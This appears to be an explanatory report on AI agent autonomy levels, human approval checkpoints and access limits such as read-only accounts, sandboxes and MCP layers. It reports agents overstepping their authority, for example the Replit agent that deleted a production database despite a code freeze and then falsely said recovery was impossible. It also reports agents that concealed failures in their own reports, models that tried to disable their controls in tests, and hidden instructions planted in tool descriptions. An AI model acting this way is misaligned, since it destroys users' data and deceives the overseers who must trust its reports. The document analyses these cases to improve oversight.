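# Autonomy limits and human checkpoints for AI agents, and whether human oversight of them works

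## What are AI agents, and what does it mean for a human to be in command of one?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take several steps towards a goal, acting on other systems through tools. Companies use agents to write and test software, answer customers, handle IT requests and draft internal reports. There is no agreed definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as a guide for organisations that deploy agents. It lists the features that agents usually share: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal set by a user. Software agents are not new, and some only follow fixed rules, but those that regulators now focus on mostly run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots.

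Agents can change files, accounts and records, so the people who build, buy and regulate them try to keep them safe by limiting what they can access and what they may decide alone, and by requiring a person's approval before certain actions. It is easy to write an approval requirement into a policy, but much harder to ensure that the person approving stops harmful actions.

### How an agent works

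A language model on its own produces only text. To make an agent, a developer surrounds the model with software that supplies instructions, some memory of earlier steps, and a set of tools. A tool might read a file, run a command, query a database or send an email. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. Each such action on another system is a tool call. The model uses the result to produce its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or a person stops the agent.

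Suppose an online shop has a coding agent with access to its repository, which holds the shop's source code, and its production database, which holds the live records of customers and orders. An engineer asks the agent to find out why customers who have changed their email address no longer get receipts, and to fix the problem.

The agent first writes a short plan. Its first tool call searches the repository for the code that sends receipts, and it opens the three files the search returns. It then queries the database and finds that each affected customer has two records, an older one with the old address and a newer one with the new address, and that the shop has been sending receipts to the old address. It edits the code so that receipts go to the newest record, and runs the tests, which pass. A competent engineer would have done the same so far. But the duplicate records that caused the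 fault remain, so the agent's next tool call is a command to delete the older record of each pair from the production database.

Nobody asked for that deletion or ruled it out. It is a reasonable guess at what the engineer would want, but it would be a disaster if the older records held the customers' order histories.

The developer could hardly have found this mistake in advance, because nobody wrote the sequence of steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that because developers build agents to work across many tasks without step-by-step instructions, no one can list all the possible sequences of actions, let alone test them. They conclude that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it is running.

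### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

If the engineer had put the same problem to a chatbot with no tools, and it had suggested the same deletion command, she would have had to connect to the database and run the command herself. She might still have done so without thinking, but the records would have stayed in place until she did. With the agent, the records are gone as soon as the surrounding software executes the tool call, without any further action from her.

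How much this matters depends on whether someone can undo the action. An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day, to use one of IMDA's examples, can rebook it, but it can't take back an email sent to someone outside the company. If the shop in the example has a backup of its database, it would have to spend an afternoon restoring the data and would perhaps lose the orders placed since the last backup. Without a backup, the loss is permanent.

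An agent's errors also carry forward, because each step starts from the results of earlier ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents a stock figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or far too little. A person who looks only at the end of the process may see nothing wrong. The coding agent could truthfully report in its closing message that receipts now reach the right address and all tests pass. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch such errors, and they cite research in which agents' own reports concealed failures. Theirs is a position paper, written to make a case, but the coding example supports their point about outputs, since nothing in the output shows that order histories are missing.

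### What an agent can do and what it may decide

Two properties of the coding agent made the deletion possible. It had a tool and a permission that let it delete records, and it could choose to do so without asking. IMDA calls the first property the agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. The second is autonomy, the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards its goal. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how much humans take part.

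An administrator at the shop can shrink the action-space by giving the agent a database account that can read records but not alter them. The deletion command then fails regardless of the model's reasoning. To reduce the agent's autonomy instead, the company could make it follow a written procedure or wait for the engineer's approval before each edit. Several bodies have graded autonomy into numbered or named levels, but two levels each of action-space and autonomy are enough to show the basic distinction. The table adapts IMDA's illustration, which also concerns a software engineering agent, to the online shop.

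| | Narrow action-space | Wide action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Little autonomy** | The agent can list the files in the repository, must ask before it opens one, and cannot reach the database. | The agent can edit code and change the production database, but an engineer must approve every step. |
| **Much autonomy** | The agent reads any file it likes in order to diagnose the fault, and can change nothing. | The agent edits code, runs tests, changes the database and releases the fix to customers without asking anyone. |

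An agent that can read everything but change nothing may have complete freedom in how it works, and the worst it is likely to do inside the company's own systems is waste the engineer's time with a false diagnosis. (Reading alone would be dangerous if the agent could also send data outside the company.) An agent that can rewrite the production database but must ask before every step has almost no freedom, yet it could do as much damage as one that never has to ask, because the only safeguard is the engineer's attention.

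Requiring approval leaves an agent with all its abilities but makes their use depend on a person's decision. This is easy to miss when a company describes its agent as "under human control". How well the requirement works depends on how carefully that person reviews each request. If the engineer approves every request without reading it, her agent will do exactly what an unsupervised one would have done, only more slowly. A read-only database account, by contrast, stops the agent from changing the data even when she is tired.

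Some agents have a very wide action-space from the outset. A computer use agent, as IMDA calls it, operates a computer and browser by scrolling, clicking and typing, so it can in principle do whatever a person at that computer could do. Developers don't have to define a separate tool for each action, so administrators have no short list of tools to inspect.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

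The usual terms for human oversight of AI come from European policy. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, presented its non-binding *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group named human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve oversight. The Commission repeated the group's definitions almost word for word in a policy paper of the same date, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

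In that paper, human-in-the-loop means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system, which the Commission said is often impossible or unwise. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in an hour, so the term now usually also covers a looser arrangement, in which a person takes part in each decision of a given kind before it takes effect. For example, an engineer is in the loop in this looser sense if they must approve every change to the production database but not every file the agent opens.

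Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three earlier uses. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, people's responses trained the system. An engineer who answers a coding agent's requests may be doing all three while also trying to get her own work done.

The European Commission used "human-on-the-loop" to mean that people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it while it operates. Later writers have mostly dropped the part about design. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes a system that acts by itself while a person watches in real time and can step in. For example, a bank's software blocks suspicious payments, and an analyst reviews and reverses some of the blocks. At the online shop, an operations team would watch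 the agent's actions live and have a button to halt it.

Human-in-command is broader than either. The Commission defined it as the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use the system in any situation. That includes deciding not to use it, setting how much discretion humans keep while it runs, and making sure that someone can override it. The people in command of the coding agent are therefore probably those who decided that the shop would have one, that it could access the production database, and under what conditions they would take it away, rather than the engineers who work with it.

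The term "human-in-command" goes back at least to 31 May 2017, when the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) recommended a human-in-command approach in an opinion on artificial intelligence. The EESC is an advisory body in which employers, trade unions and other civil society groups comment on EU policy. *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the opinion's text in the Polish edition of the EU's Official Journal, records a vote of 159 to 3 with 14 abstentions. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, explained in the committee's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, that she meant more than technical control. People should also decide "if, when and how AI is used", including which jobs and which medical decisions to hand over at all. When the Commission announced its expert group in March 2018, Muller said the announcement fully took up the opinion's requests, including one for a European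 ethical code, according to the news site EU Reporter. The expert group's guidelines, published thirteen months later, used the committee's term. This is good circumstantial evidence, though not proof, that the group took it from the committee.

Not everyone uses the term this way. *Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from the certification company SGS and the research centre Know-Center, equates human-in-command with "human autonomy", meaning a person's active involvement in all of a system's decisions. Its example is a pocket calculator, which does nothing until the user presses a key. This is nearly the opposite of the expert group's 2019 meaning, under which a person can be in command without looking at any individual decision. The white paper also criticises writers for using the terminology of oversight vaguely and inconsistently. The EESC's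 2017 opinion is slightly inconsistent too, since a passage about work applies the same term to employees who keep enough autonomy and control over their own jobs.

A supplier who promises a customer that humans remain "in command" of an agent might mean that a person triggers every action, or only that a board approved the purchase. This report uses the term in its 2019 sense, in which humans decide whether, when and how to use the system, and can overrule or withdraw it.

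These arrangements can coexist. The shop's directors may be in command of the coding agent while an operations team watches it and an engineer approves its database changes. But the directors depend on the team and the engineer, because they can overrule a decision only if somebody notices it, and withdraw a dangerous agent only after somebody has recognised the danger.

### The checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point in a task at which the agent must stop until a human approves, edits or refuses what comes next. The surrounding software holds the model's request for a tool call, shows it to a person and waits for a decision before executing anything. A checkpoint on a single tool call is a permission prompt. In the running example, the engineer would see the deletion command on her screen and be asked whether to run it on the production database. She could approve it, rewrite it to spare the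 order histories, or refuse it.

In principle, this restores the human step that the agent had removed, but only if the engineer examines the command. She might not, for two well-known reasons: automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. Researchers were studying it long before coding agents existed. Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has been reliable. If an agent has been right all week, the engineer has good reason to expect that it is right now, and she will usually be correct.

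The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, in particular by preventing or mitigating harm. That is a demanding standard, and a company's records may not show whether it has been met. The log shows the same approval whether the engineer spends ten minutes on the deletion command and wrongly decides it is safe, or clicks without reading it. That entry may help settle who was responsible, which is a legitimate purpose of a checkpoint, but it doesn't restore the deleted order histories. The question is whether requiring human approval prevents harm, that is, whether and under what conditions people refuse an agent's action when they should.

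## How are levels of autonomy defined, and how is one chosen?

Engineers drew up scales of autonomy decades before anyone built agents on language models, and most scales in use today borrow from theirs.

### The scales that agents inherited

The best-known scale of autonomy has ten levels. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their arms and sensors. In the wording that later became standard, the computer gives no help at level 1, and at levels 2 to 4 it offers every option, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before going ahead. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it informs the human afterwards. At level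 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

A permission prompt is a level 5 arrangement, so the agent does not act if nobody answers. If the online shop's coding agent asks to delete the older customer records while the engineer is at lunch, the records will still be there when she returns, whereas at level 6 they would probably be gone.

Designers can automate the stages of a task to different degrees, which a single ten-level scale does not show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. If the coding agent needs approval for database changes, it still does the first three stages by itself. It searches the code, works out why receipts go astray and picks the deletion as the remedy. Only the last stage needs the engineer's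 approval, and she has to judge the command from information the agent gathered and a diagnosis it made. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In this case, the engineer's job has changed from investigating a fault to checking a finished investigation. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions of the levels more seriously than expected.

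The SAE J3016 driving levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere), made autonomy scales familiar to regulators and the public. At level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, while at level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver must take over on request.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, so they name each level after the user's remaining role.

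| User's role | Who plans | Who acts | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** (L1) | The user | The agent, when the user calls on it | The user runs the whole workflow, and the agent does nothing without a request or an approval. |
| **Collaborator** (L2) | Both | Both, often in parallel | The user edits the plan, sees the agent's work and can take over any part of it. |
| **Consultant** (L3) | The agent, with the user's advice | The agent | The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over or edit directly. |
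| **Approver** (L4) | The agent | The agent | The user specifies beforehand which actions need approval, and helps when the agent gets stuck. |
| **Observer** (L5) | The agent | The agent | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and request the same at every level to show that the levels concern only the interaction. Their example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, but the example of the shop's missing receipts works just as well.

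As an operator, the engineer decides to look at the receipts code first and tells the agent to find it. When she turns to the database, the agent may point out the duplicate records and suggest deleting the older ones, but it doesn't act until she tells it to. As a collaborator, she rewrites the agent's draft plan. She might work on the database herself, because she knows the production data is delicate, and leave the code to the agent.

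If she is a consultant, the agent plans and does all the work but asks her questions, such as which record the shop should trust when a customer has two. She can then mention the order histories. If she is an approver, the agent decides on the deletion itself and asks her only to confirm it, provided that she put database deletions on the list of actions that need approval. If she listed only software releases, it doesn't ask her. If she is an observer, she can find the deletion in the log afterwards.

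Moving from consultant to approver reduces the user's input more than it may seem to. In the research example, the consultant's agent asks what the user needs from the final report, while the approver's agent picks a bullet-pointed format and asks for a yes or no. The second question takes less time to answer, and probably less thought. Feng and colleagues consider the approver level ideal for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, but list "meaningless rubber stamping" among its unsolved problems.

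The role names can be misleading. OpenAI's Operator agent shares its name with one of the roles, but Feng and colleagues class it at the collaborator level. More importantly, they define the "user" as whoever or whatever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. An agent at the approver level could therefore work without any human approving its actions.

### A design choice, and a certificate for it

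Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is the developer's decision and doesn't simply follow from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unsupervised all day. If this is right, a company that buys a better model doesn't have to give it more freedom.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but argue that the two can't vary freely in practice. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances a human has to correct it, so its tools should allow only what the model can handle reliably alone. These positions are compatible, since a developer can choose any combination even though many are bad.

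Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the choice of level visible to others. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would send a working copy of the agent to an outside body, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, along with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests and then issue the certificate or send the case back. Adding a tool that can manipulate a database would require renewing the certificate, though minor changes could go through a faster review.

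To test an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest running it on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it fails, a standby user gives it approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. This seems to make the level depend on capability again. An agent that stops to ask permission and a poor agent that never asks for anything would both fail the unassisted round, though the poor agent would be more dangerous in real use. The success rate alone would not distinguish them, but logs of who asked for what might.

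### Scales that measure different things

Singapore's framework cites Feng and colleagues and condenses their scheme into four degrees of human involvement. In the first, "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action. In the second, the agent and human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can step in at any time. In the third, the agent operates and the human approves. The agent stops only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount, or when there is a failure. In the fourth, the human only observes, and there may be an audit afterwards.

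This scale drops the consultant level, and its middle levels differ mainly in which actions trigger a request to the human. The coding agent's deletion writes to a database, so a human collaborator would see it before it ran. Under the looser level, the human would see it first only if someone had already classified it as critical, which isn't certain because it removes some records and not the whole database.

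*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much the model's output determines what the program does. In a "simple processor", the program just prints the output. In a "router", the output determines which of the developer's prewritten paths the program follows. At the next level, it determines which tool the program uses and with what inputs. In a "multi-step agent", it also determines whether the program continues. In a "fully autonomous agent", the model writes new code and the system executes it.

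The shop's coding agent writes code and runs it, so it fits the description of the top level even if the engineer approves every single command. Feng and colleagues would put the same agent near the bottom or at the approver level, depending on who does the planning. (Mitchell and colleagues also give a narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent confined to a test environment would probably not meet it.)

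According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, scales of agent autonomy may grade performance on tasks, the agent's role or the user's role. The same number can therefore mean different things on different scales, and advertising a "level 3 agent" tells customers very little unless the supplier names the scale. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a level 3 agent consults its user. On the scale that Mirsky (2025) modelled on the driving levels in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, a level 3 agent has full autonomy in some conditions but might ask a human to take over. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, prefer a three-level scale from 1990 for its simplicity. Level 3 is the top level of that scale, where a system develops its own objectives.

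### The dispute over fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as they cede more control to an agent. They collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and the news, and identified 14 values at stake, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value they judged how benefits and risks change as autonomy rises. Sometimes both grow. A more autonomous agent can be a more useful assistant, for example, but may also take people's jobs. They found that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy. They argue that below the top level of autonomy, developers control what code an agent can use and can, for instance, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent at the top level can write and run new code, which can open security breaches that no developer foresaw.

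"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and concludes that humans should always keep some control. The conclusion rests on argument, not on a count of the harms at each level. The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example supports human control where people have a second source to check against, but an engineer looking at a permission prompt often has only the agent's own account.

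Mitchell and colleagues mention three arguments that people make for full autonomy. It would help science understand human intelligence, strong AI could offset human error, and artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that even such a system should leave humans some control. Adewumi and colleagues, who also oppose full autonomy, reply to six counterarguments, including that human involvement is a bottleneck that slows progress. They answer that removing people would make them redundant and take away their sense of value. That may be true, but it doesn't show that keeping people involved makes the system safer. They have a stronger reply to the argument that developers' own safety measures are enough, citing tests in which leading models, strongly nudged to pursue a goal, tried to disable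 the controls on them.

Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of an L5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they say that if the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's interventions could introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. They also think careful development may be justifiable in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

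This dispute is partly about definitions. "Fully autonomous" means running new code without preset constraints in one paper, setting one's own goals without responsible human oversight in another, and leaving the user only an off-switch in a third. An agent sealed in a test environment can be fully autonomous by Feng and colleagues' definition without being the kind of system that Mitchell and colleagues oppose building. The rest of the dispute is about whether having a person who can intervene makes the result better or worse, which is a factual question whose answer may vary by task.

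### One agent, several levels

The shop's coding agent might read any file without asking, edit code that a colleague reviews before release, and wait for approval before it changes the database. A single level for the whole agent would be wrong for most of its work. Safin and Balta instead let the level vary within a task, so a checkpoint moves the agent towards the approver level only at that step.

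Safin and Balta also add a separate five-level scale for agency, meaning the actions available to the agent. It starts with reasoning over supplied text and rises through sandboxed tools, read-only access and changes that are easy to undo, to changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. Reversibility belongs on this scale because it is a property of the action, whoever approves it. Using both scales, they can explain why they accept an agent that scans new legislation unsupervised and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, while an equally autonomous agent that files contracts faces the highest barriers to practical use.

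A middle level of autonomy can work worse than a higher or lower one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with a simulated control task in which people and an automated system did worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. The task was very different from software engineering, so the result is weak evidence about how well an engineer and a coding agent would collaborate, but it is a reason to test a shared arrangement before trusting it.

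A level also describes a role without showing that anyone can fill it, and one obstacle is the agent itself. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that sent emails, ran commands and managed files, placed them at level 2 of Mirsky's scale because they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. An agent that rarely registers doubt will rarely consult the person it is supposed to ask when in doubt. Safin and Balta therefore distinguish escalation, in which the agent decides when to stop, from a checkpoint, which stops it at a fixed step however confident it is. Only a checkpoint would have helped in the shop's case, because the agent took the deletion for an ordinary part of the repair.

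The other difficulty is that calling the engineer an approver doesn't give her the time to read the command, or the knowledge that the older records contain order histories. Feng and colleagues make a related point about tests of whether an agent can earn money by itself. If an agent needs only a simple approval from a user to succeed, its risks are similar to those of an agent that succeeds alone, even though the latter may look more dangerous.

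### Choosing a level

IMDA advises starting with the risk of the particular use, which depends on how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Access to sensitive data, the power to change records and the difficulty of undoing a change all make a failure worse. IMDA lists autonomy under likelihood, because an agent that picks its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a written procedure. On this view, reducing the coding agent's autonomy should make a wrong deletion less likely, but it won't make one less damaging.

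This is somewhat circular, because the level of autonomy is partly a cause of the risk and partly a response to it. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, uses Feng and colleagues' five levels in its risk assessment and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. IMDA describes the case of Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that instead assessed the tasks first and then decided how much autonomy the agent should have for each.

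Dayos replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request and either resolves it or passes it to a human. Before the agent went live, the company scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to assign each type to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical requests | What the agent may do |
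|---|---|---|---|
| **1**: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | It proposes a solution, and the employee who raised the ticket confirms or objects. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample "biweekly". |
| **2**: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | It investigates and writes up a diagnosis with a proposed fix. A qualified engineer must approve before anything runs. |
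| **3**: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases to production, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. Humans do the work. |

The engineers are therefore observers for most tickets and approvers for nearly a third. Tier 3 falls outside the scale because Dayos keeps that work away from the agent instead of having someone supervise it. The company says it will reconsider this for specific actions as safeguards improve. This division of work seems a sensible use of engineers' attention, because approving every password reset would leave them less time for the diagnoses in Tier 2, where a mistake is more serious.

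The bottom tier deserves more suspicion than its label suggests. Dayos reasons that errors there do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but can't make the wrong person forget what they have already read, and they could have had a long time to read it if "biweekly" means every two weeks. The employee who confirms the solution is also the one who wanted the access, so the confirmation checks whether the ticket is solved but hardly checks whether it was legitimate. The agent also sorts the tickets, so if it mistakes a change of permissions for a routine access request, no engineer sees the change before it takes effect. The auditor gets a record of how the agent classified each ticket in the sample, which is the right thing to check, but IMDA's account gives no figures for how often the agent was wrong.

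The shop could sort the coding agent's work fairly quickly with the same three questions. Searching the repository is harmless and can go unsupervised. Edits to the code are easy to undo until the shop releases them, so a review before release is probably enough. Deleting customer records is severe and hard to reverse, but it should be rare enough for an engineer to examine each request properly and act as an approver. If the shop doesn't really need the agent to delete customer records, though, it would do better to put deletions in Tier 3 and remove the permission.

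## How can an agent's range of action be limited?

Organisations can limit an agent through its instructions or its permissions. The shop's engineer could instruct the coding agent to leave customer records alone, but that works only if the model follows the instruction. A read-only database account blocks deletion whatever the model outputs. IMDA advises organisations to prefer enforced limits like this, especially for higher-risk actions, and to add monitoring or human review where they have to rely on weaker ones.

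### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform creates software from users' descriptions. After nine days the agent deleted the app's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr's own account.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant no changes to the live system, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only in his messages, although Fortune (2025) described it as a protective measure, and Replit's platform had no way to enforce one. Lemkin also had not realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data. The agent had permission to delete from that database.

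The agent's messages afterwards made things worse by stating that recovery was impossible. Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out, and Lemkin did get the data back. The agent also produced an explanation that it had "panicked" at empty query results, but there is little reason to trust this more than the false statement about recovery. The explanation also isn't needed to understand why the deletion command succeeded once the model had produced it.

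Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company then changed what the agent could reach. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it only through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect live data indirectly, because when a user publishes an app, Replit applies to the production database any structural changes the agent made in the development database, such as removing a column. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so protecting the data at that stage depends on the user's attention.

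### How far instructions work

Telling an agent clearly what it may do seems to help a lot. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless tasks and looked for actions beyond the request, such as deleting unrelated files. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when they removed that statement. However, users rarely list everything that an agent may and may not touch.

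*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The tasks left the forbidden actions technically possible, so only the model's own behaviour kept it within bounds. Across four models and three kinds of surrounding software, agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model and software to 26.6% for the worst. Giving the models more room to reason made almost no difference overall. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because the tasks reproduce situations in which agents are known to overstep.

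Newer models may be better at this, though progress is uneven. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That month OpenAI also cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Two months earlier, Antipov (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, 2026) described a case much like Lemkin's, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, but this time backups restored only part of the data.

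An instruction can also drop out of the model's working memory. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox the agent began deleting emails, apparently because the rule was lost when the software condensed a much larger volume of mail (SmarterArticles, *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026). Nothing outside the model blocked the deletions, so Yue's instruction was not a checkpoint.

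### Tools, data and networks

Enforced limits usually follow the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the tools, data and permissions its task needs. The simplest version is a short list of allowed tools, but a list alone is too coarse. In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), an agent allowed to use the payment function send_money(recipient, amount) can pay anyone unless the software also checks the recipient. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five points: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what values the agent passes to it, how much data comes back, and how much authority the agent hands to a sub-agent (another agent that it starts for part of the task).

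Giving an agent a narrow tool does little to limit it if a more powerful one stays available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing data, but what it can read needs limits too. When *SNARE* (2026) tested four coding agents on a request to move a database to a new structure, all four exposed the production credentials (the passwords or keys that give access to the live system). A read-only database account is poor protection if the agent can also open a file with the password to an account that can write.

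A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a temporary virtual computer, in which an agent can run code without affecting other systems. If the coding agent deletes everything in its sandbox, the engineer starts a new one. Network restrictions determine which addresses the agent can contact from the sandbox. Blocking outgoing traffic stops the agent from sending out customer data, and blocking the open web keeps out prompt injections, planted text that a model may treat as instructions. Isolation sometimes fails. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported models acting outside their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, partly to strengthen its isolation and network controls.

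### Money, time and the order of steps

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. In the case study IMDA published, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each run, stating which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The credential covers one payroll cycle, so a copy that leaked afterwards should be useless. The ceiling on the total limits the loss, but it wouldn't by itself catch a swap of two employees' salaries.

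Credentials can expire after a set period or a set number of calls, as do the tokens that *SafeHarness* (2026) issues for each tool. Rate limits cap how often an agent may act, which gives people time to notice problems. But a rate limit only helps if it restricts the right thing. One database command can delete every record in a table, so a limit of ten commands a minute would not protect the data, while a limit of ten changed records per task might.

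Allow and deny rules sort actions into those that always go ahead and those that never do, usually with a middle group that needs a person's approval. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking but needs approval to edit one or run a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. Approval for edits lasts for one session, whereas approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Rules that recognise commands by their pattern can let an unapproved command through. In Tencent's example, a familiar command that fetches documentation later appears with a second command attached, which writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy's monitoring can then require new approval.

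A company can also fix the order of steps by building the sequence into the surrounding software, so that the agent can't start one step before the previous one has finished. Describing the procedure in the prompt only instructs the agent to follow it. Bank of Singapore does something like this with agents that draft memos on where clients' wealth came from. Each agent only extracts, drafts or checks, and it runs only when a predefined workflow starts it. However, a fixed procedure can't deal with cases that nobody foresaw, and handling those is often the reason for wanting an agent.

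### Functions and screens

All these limits are easier to enforce when an agent acts through a few typed functions, which accept only specified kinds of input. Suppose the shop's agent has a function change_email(customer, new_address). The software can check that the customer exists, that the address is well formed and that the agent has changed no more than ten addresses today. The developer also knows in advance what each call will do.

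A computer use agent produces clicks and keystrokes instead. A filter between the agent and the computer receives a click at a certain point on the screen, but whether that click saves or deletes a record depends on what the screen shows at that moment. To block deletions, the filter would have to interpret the screen, probably with another AI model, and it would sometimes get this wrong. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) covers current efforts to enforce access policies on agents whose tools have well-defined meanings, and describes writing those policies as an unsolved problem even for these agents.

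Administrators therefore have to limit a computer use agent from the outside, with a separate machine, a user account with few rights and a short list of reachable websites. The shop's database can still reject a deletion that began as a mouse click. But if an outside website doesn't offer accounts with reduced rights, the agent can do anything there that its user can.

An agent with two tools may have a far wider range of action than one with fifty, because a single tool can allow many different actions. A coding agent's shell is one tool with one text input, but through it the agent can do almost anything the operating system permits. A function that runs any text it receives as a database command gives the agent similarly broad access to the database.

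### The layer between agent and tools

Companies can put many of these checks in one place, between the agent and its tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard from Anthropic for connecting the two. An MCP server receives the agent's request, passes it to the underlying system and returns the result. IMDA suggests using this layer to filter out sensitive data, log every interaction and allow only trusted servers. The shop's server could, for example, blank out card numbers before customer records reach the model. Its log would also show what the agent did without relying on the agent's own account, which was wrong in Lemkin's case.

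The layer controls only what passes through it. If the coding agent also has a shell and finds the database password in a file, it can connect directly without appearing in the server's log. An untrusted MCP server may itself contain code that copies out the user's data. Someone could also add a hidden instruction to a tool's description, such as one to copy every email to an outside address. *SafeHarness* guards against such changes by signing each description when an administrator registers the tool and blocking the tool if the signature no longer matches.

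### Whose authority does an agent have?

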